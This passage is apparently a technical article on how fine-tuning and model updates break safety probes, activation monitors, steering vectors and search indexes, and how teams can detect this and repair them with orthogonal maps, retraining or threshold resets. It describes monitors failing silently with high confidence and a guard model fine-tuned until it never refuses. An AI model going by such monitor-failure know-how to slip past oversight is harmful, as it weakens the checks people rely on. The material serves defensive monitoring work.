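*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* also compared average activations on such plots. On Qwen 3B, models trained with the penalty stayed among the closest to the original, while those trained with ordinary SFT and two other methods often moved further. Limiting changes to the weights appears to limit drift in the activations too. But the penalty also affected forgetting, so the plots can't show whether the smaller drift caused the better scores. One of the other methods gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. It often moved the Qwen models' activations furthest, yet it preserved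 their other abilities slightly better than the penalty did, while teaching them less mathematics.

*Subspace Chronicles* (2023) reports angles of about 60 degrees between BERT probes. This is compatible with weight subspaces turning by less than 1 degree, because a probe's weights also depend on the examples used to train it. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared trained models, but they didn't turn a subspace back and measure the effect.

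A more direct test of whether rotation causes forgetting would be to take the card-game model at its early peak and rotate its singular subspaces by the same angles as SFT did, but in random planes, leaving the singular values unchanged. If accuracy under the changed rule fell as far as it did during SFT, the size of the angles would be a good warning sign. If it fell much less, the damage would depend on the particular directions of SFT's rotation, and the angles alone would be unlikely to distinguish harmful updates from harmless ones.

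## Checking and repairing classifiers after a model update

A model update can break the safety probes and search indexes built on the old model's vectors. It can also break a steering vector, which engineers add to a layer's activations to push the model toward some behavior. After an update, the team has to check whether each tool still works and, if not, whether a rotation can repair it or they need to build a new one.

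### A simulated collapse

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that safety classifiers collapse after about 1 degree of drift. They used two language models, Qwen-0.6B and Qwen-4B-Instruct, to embed 10,000 reader comments from Civil Comments, a collection that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity. They scaled each vector to length 1 and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, to recognize toxic comments. They simulated a model update by altering the test vectors rather than updating either model, then ran the unchanged classifier on the altered vectors.

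The classifier's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90 on the original vectors and dropped to about 0.50 (chance level) once the drift parameter σ passed 0.02. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. Predictions made with 90% confidence were correct 56% of the time.

Confidence stays high because logistic regression turns any score far from zero into a probability near 0 or 1. Noise can flip a score's sign and still leave it far from zero, so the classifier gives the wrong label with high confidence. A team that monitors only average confidence could therefore miss a complete failure.

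### Checking the figure of 1 degree

The paper's appendix defines three kinds of drift, each followed by rescaling to length 1:

- Gaussian drift adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every coordinate.
- Directional drift adds the same vector of length σ to every embedding.
- Rotational drift mixes each embedding with a randomly rotated copy of itself, which turns it by about σ × 90 degrees.

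The smaller model's embeddings have 896 dimensions, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. Random noise in that many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so it turns a vector of length 1 by arctan 0.6, or about 31 degrees. Only directional drift gives an angle close to 1 degree.

| σ | Gaussian | Directional | Rotational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17° | 0.6° | 0.9° |
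| 0.02 | 31° | 1.1° | 1.8° |
| 0.15 | 77° | 8.5° | 13.5° |

Sahoo and colleagues describe a sharp drop in AUC between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.02. Gaussian noise at those levels would rotate the vectors by 17 to 31 degrees. The figure of 1 degree would be right if the vectors had a length of about 30 before the noise was added, but according to the appendix, they are scaled to length 1 when they are extracted.

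The results for directional drift are harder to explain. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes every score by nearly the same amount. This can push many comments across the classifier's threshold, but it hardly changes their order, so the AUC stays almost the same. Yet the paper reports an AUC of roughly 0.46 to 0.52 for all three kinds of drift at the largest σ. The published formula can't produce this for directional drift, so the code probably did something different.

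The paper's explanation for the Gaussian case doesn't account for the result either. It estimates a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at σ = 0.02 and treats this as the point where classification fails. If the scores in each class are roughly Gaussian, that much noise would lower an AUC of 0.85 only to about 0.80. Lowering it to 0.51 would require noise about 41 times as large as the spread of scores within a class.

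The experiment therefore doesn't show how much drift a classifier can tolerate. Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic comments about 20% harder to separate from harmless ones. But their instruction-tuned model has nearly seven times as many parameters as their base model, so model size could explain the difference.

### Old probes on real updates

Real updates often turn the vectors by similar angles but do much less damage. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Tsatsos then ran each probe unchanged on the developer's chat version of its base model and on a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

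The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. In the imitation models, the cosine between a prompt's old and new vectors was 0.79 to 0.96, a turn of 16 to 38 degrees. Gaussian noise with σ between 0.01 and 0.02 would turn the vectors about as much.

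Tsatsos also derives how much a turn should lower the AUC in a simple case, where each class is a round Gaussian cloud and the class averages are d′ standard deviations apart. Along a probe at an angle θ to the line between the averages, the separation is d′ cos θ and the spread of scores is unchanged. The AUC is therefore Φ(d′ cos θ/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the AUC starts at 0.85 with θ at 0, a turn of 1 degree lowers it by less than 0.0001, and a turn of 31 degrees lowers it to 0.81.

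In the imitation models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, compared with the 82% to 86% this rule predicts. They probably did better because part of the rotation was in directions they don't use.

A small angle doesn't guarantee that a probe will still work, because real vectors vary more along some directions than others. If a probe reads a direction along which the vectors hardly vary, even a slight rotation can mix in much larger variation from another direction and obscure the signal.

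In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that fine-tuning often seriously damages probes. Duan trained probes for four properties at six layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested them after up to 12 updates of each model.

| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization with bitsandbytes | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
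| Quantization with GPTQ or AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The damage varied widely between properties. Across all updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for the probe that detects personal information, but in only 8% for the probe that separates requests a model should refuse from safe ones that resemble them. The second probe was trained on XSTest, the only dataset that Duan and Tsatsos both used, and their results on it agree. The personal information probe may be fragile because it relies on low-variance directions, as Duan suggests, or because some of the updates trained the models to remove such information.

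### When only the threshold fails

After a model update, a classifier can become unusable even if it ranks inputs as well as before. A team usually chooses a score threshold that flags a small share of harmless prompts, such as 1%, and keeps it fixed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happened to such thresholds in 18 tests on public model updates. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks inputs, changed by at most 0.0058 in every test.

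A shift in the scores alone can raise a classifier's false positive rate without changing its AUC. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An update that raises those scores by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold only 1.03 above the new average, and about 15% of harmless prompts then exceed it. If the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, their ranking relative to harmless prompts doesn't change, so the AUC doesn't either.

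The share of harmless prompts that were flagged at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, but in only two of the other nine, and it fell by at least half in one. The two groups used different kinds of updates and different input formats, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

### The check in order

1. **Run the old classifier on the new vectors.** Use labeled inputs that played no part in training it. Record the AUC, the share of harmless inputs flagged and the share of harmful inputs caught at the existing threshold, and compare them with the old model's results on the same inputs. If nothing has changed by an amount that matters, no repair is needed.
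2. **Measure the movement along the classifier's weights.** If x is an input's old vector, y its new one and w the weights, the score changes by (y − x)w. Average this change separately for harmful and harmless inputs, and record its spread. If both averages moved equally and the spread is small, only the threshold needs adjusting. The AUC falls if the two averages moved closer together, or if the spread is large compared with the old spread of scores within a class.
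3. **Fit an orthogonal map on paired inputs.** Run the same texts through both models. These texts need no labels, but they should resemble what the classifier will receive, including harmful requests. As explained earlier, there should be more texts than dimensions.
4. **Test the mapped classifier on held-out inputs.** Use labeled inputs that played no part in fitting the map. Train a new classifier on the new model's vectors as well, because its score shows how much of the information is still available.

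### Carrying a probe into the new space

Let x̄ and ȳ be the average vectors of the old and new models on the paired inputs, and let Q be the orthogonal map that best fits the centered new vectors to the centered old ones. A new vector y, written as a row, is mapped to

(y − ȳ)Q + x̄.

The old probe computes the score xw + b. Applying it to the mapped vector gives

[(y − ȳ)Q + x̄]w + b = y(Qw) + b + (x̄ − ȳQ)w.

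The mapping followed by the old probe is itself a linear probe on the new vectors, with weights Qw and offset b + (x̄ − ȳQ)w. The team can calculate both once, so the mapping adds no work for each input.

For example, suppose the update rotates the four inputs from the first section by 90 degrees and then shifts them all by (3, 2). The old probe uses only the first number, so w is the column (1, 0) and b = 0. The old average is (0, 0), the new average is (3, 2), and Q has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The new weights Qw are (0, 1) and the new offset is −2.

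| Input | Old vector | New vector | Old score | Unchanged probe | Carried probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | (1, 4) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (−2, −2) | (5, 0) | −2 | 5 | −2 |
| C | (−1, 1) | (2, 1) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| D | (1, −1) | (4, 3) | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The unchanged probe labels all four inputs positive, but the carried probe reproduces the old scores exactly. If the team rotated the weights but forgot the offset, C's score would be 1 instead of −1, so the probe would wrongly label C positive.

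Many probes take standardized inputs, in which each coordinate has its average subtracted and is then divided by its standard deviation. Before applying these formulas, the team has to convert such a probe to work on raw vectors by dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation and adjusting the offset.

A steering vector v needs no offset, because engineers add it to an activation and the averages cancel. Written as a column, it becomes Qv in the new space. If the fit also includes a scale factor c, so that the mapped vector is c(y − ȳ)Q + x̄, a probe's weights become cQw but the steering vector becomes Qv/c, because the map multiplies whatever we add to a new vector by c. With an unrestricted linear map A in place of Q, the probe's weights become Aw, but converting the steering vector requires the inverse of A, which may not exist or may greatly amplify errors.

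### Reading the results

The table shows four possible outcomes, with invented AUC values.

| Old probe, old model | Old probe, new model | Carried probe | New probe | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 | Mostly rotation | Use the map |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 | The shape changed | Retrain |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | The property is harder to read at this layer | Try another layer or a more flexible classifier |
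| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | If error rates changed, the scores shifted or spread out | Reset the threshold |

The carried probe's offset adds the same number to every score, which can't affect the AUC, so any improvement in AUC must come from the rotation. This applies only to the direction the probe uses, and the rest of the layer may have changed in ways that no rotation can undo.

A poor result for the carried probe can also come from a badly fitted map. Least squares gives little weight to low-variance directions, so if the probe relies on one of them, the map may be inaccurate in that direction. Refitting the map with twice as many inputs helps check for this. If the held-out AUC rises noticeably, the first map was fitted on too little data, and it is too early to conclude that the shape changed.

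Some updates destroy the shape of a model's representations. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* describes how further fine-tuning on harmless data affected guard models, which are language models trained to screen requests and answers. One of them, Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of the time to never refusing, and its CKA with the original model fell to zero. Because CKA ignores rotations, no orthogonal map could reverse that fall.

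### How well maps repair probes

Duan fitted one map for each model, update and layer on unlabeled text, then applied the old probes to the mapped vectors. Duan doesn't specify that the maps were orthogonal. Of 216 cases, 111 had lost enough accuracy to need repair, and the maps repaired them all. A case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC, which is lenient, but the individual results are convincing. For personal information, the AUC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and the maps brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random orthogonal maps and maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes much worse.

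New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in a sample of 42 cases. In those cases the information had evidently survived the update, but the old probes were using the wrong direction in the embedding space to detect it.

Maps don't always work this well. Shire and Kim describe a separate study that followed probes through several training stages of two language models. Mapping recovered much of the lost performance, but sometimes did worse than a newly trained probe or even the unchanged one.

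Restoring the AUC also doesn't restore the threshold. Shire and Kim applied maps to three groups of nine updates and counted how often the share of harmless prompts flagged was off by more than a factor of 1.5. This happened in 13 of 27 cases with an orthogonal map and in all 27 with a map fitted by ridge regression. Ridge regression may have done worse because it pulls its predictions toward the average, which narrows the spread of scores.

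Resetting the threshold fixes this more directly. The team runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. In the first nine tests, this brought the average share flagged to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. Resetting needs no new labels, but it can't help a classifier whose ranking has gotten worse.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each input by the angles between its vector and the vectors of 300 or 600 reference texts, called anchors. This avoids fitting a map. Rotating the space doesn't change these angles, so a probe trained on them can run on another model once that model has processed the anchors. The angles do change if every vector is shifted by the same offset, because they are measured from the origin.

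They tested this on separately trained models, which is harder than an ordinary update. The AUC for recognizing unsafe answers to BeaverTails prompts was 0.949 on the model used for training and 0.864 on other models. The AUC for picking the true answer in TruthfulQA fell from 0.891 to about 0.73. The method can't repair a probe that uses ordinary activations, so the team has to train the probe on angles from the start.

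There is less evidence on steering vectors. Bakker and Louizos cite a 2025 paper by Oozeer and colleagues, who learned a map for each pair of models and used it to transfer activation interventions. A good fit between vectors isn't enough to show that steering still works, because the updated model's later layers may respond differently to the same change in activations. The team should generate text with the transferred vector at several strengths and compare the results with the old model's.

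### Upgrading a search index

A search service that adopts a new embedding model would normally have to embed every document again. It can instead map each new query into the old space and search the existing index. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, compares three kinds of map for this:

- an orthogonal Procrustes map;
- a low-rank affine map, which multiplies the query by two narrow matrices and adds a shift; and
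- a small neural network with one hidden layer, which adds a nonlinear correction to the query.

Each map was trained on 20,000 documents embedded with both models, then tested in a search of a million items. The score is the share of the new model's top-ten results that the mapped search found, relative to a full re-embedding, so a score of 1 means no results were lost.

| Data and model change | No map | Procrustes | Low-rank affine | Small network |
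|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, MiniLM to MPNet | 0.652 | 0.974 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| DBpedia, MiniLM to MPNet | 0.589 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| Emotion, MiniLM to MPNet | 0.723 | 0.953 | 0.967 | 0.984 |
| Images, smaller to larger CLIP model | 0.635 | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| AG-News, GloVe to MPNet | 0.213 | 0.587 | 0.632 | 0.715 |

All the maps took less than 10 microseconds per query. The last row shows a much larger change, because GloVe provides only word embeddings, which the experiment averaged over each text.

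These scores look too good. MiniLM and MPNet are separate models, not two versions of one, so their coordinates should be unrelated. An unmapped search among a million items should find almost none of the right ones, yet it found 59% to 72%. The high scores with a map are also surprising. Vejendla trains each map to turn a new vector into the old model's vector for the same text, so a perfect map would return the old model's results. It could score 0.99 only if the two models already agreed on almost all of their top-ten lists, and then there would be little reason to upgrade.

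Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, provide evidence that is easier to interpret. They tested all 49 combinations of seven text-embedding models, using one for queries and one for documents, and judged the results by whether the retrieved documents were relevant. Searches across different models failed almost completely without a map but worked with an orthogonal one. On two of the three datasets, a stronger query model could then improve the results substantially without any change to the document embeddings. Fitting the map on more than about 10,000 documents brought little benefit.

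The two studies differ on whether a more flexible map is better. In Vejendla's tests, the orthogonal map was always the weakest of the three, but Maystre and colleagues found that it consistently beat an unrestricted linear map when the new query model was stronger than the old one. They suggest an unrestricted map fits the old vectors more closely but distorts the new model's geometry, losing some of the new model's advantage. The unrestricted map could help when the new query model was weaker, which is unusual in an upgrade.

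Maystre and colleagues also tested classifiers that predict a movie's genres from its embedding. They trained movie embeddings on ratings from successive periods, trained the classifiers on one version, and ran them on later versions. The orthogonal map again did better than the unrestricted one. Three methods that kept the versions compatible during training did better than both maps, and better than classifiers retrained on the new embeddings.

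They also prove that if the inner products between inputs are nearly the same in both models, an orthogonal map must fit well. If these products differ by at most δ in root-mean-square terms, the average squared distance after the best map is at most √(2d) δ. For unit vectors with d = 768 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.39, which still allows a typical angle of about 36 degrees. The distances measured between the seven models were well below the bound.

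If the new model has more dimensions than the old one, mapping its queries into the old space must discard part of each vector. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) splits each new embedding into the part that carries over to the old space and the remainder that is lost. If the new model has fewer dimensions, the map preserves all lengths and angles.

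Using a single map also assumes that all documents moved in a similar way. Vejendla tested this on artificial data, changing half the categories with a simple affine map and the other half with a more complicated warp. One network for the whole index scored 0.85, while separate networks for the two halves averaged 0.94.

### Mapping, retraining or re-embedding

If a team has kept its labeled texts, retraining a single linear probe usually takes less work than mapping. The team can run 1,000 labeled prompts through the new model and fit a new probe in seconds, without relabeling anything. Fitting a map for a layer with 4,096 dimensions might take 10,000 texts, each run through both models, which would be 20 times as much computation. The team needs some labeled data in either case to check the result.

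A map is more useful when the labeled texts are no longer available, for instance because the team had to delete them under privacy rules. It also saves work when many probes and steering vectors use the same layer, since one map can convert them all. Another use is for probes that predict the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request. An update may change that behavior, so the old labels can be wrong for the new model. With a map, the team doesn't have to relabel the training data, but it still needs new labels to test the probe.

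For a search index, the time a map saves depends on the number of documents. Vejendla puts re-embedding a million items at about 100 GPU-hours in one table and 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour in another. The smaller estimate matches the paper's projection of 3 to 6 GPU-weeks for a billion items. By that estimate, a map saves at most one GPU-hour on a million items. On a billion items, it replaces weeks of computation with a few minutes of fitting, plus the time to embed 20,000 documents with the new model.

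A team can also use a map temporarily while it re-embeds the documents in the background. Meanwhile, the index contains both old and new vectors, so the service has to search the two parts separately, with mapped queries for the old part and unmapped queries for the new one. If the original documents are gone, the team can't re-embed them, and a map is the only way to use the new model with the existing index.
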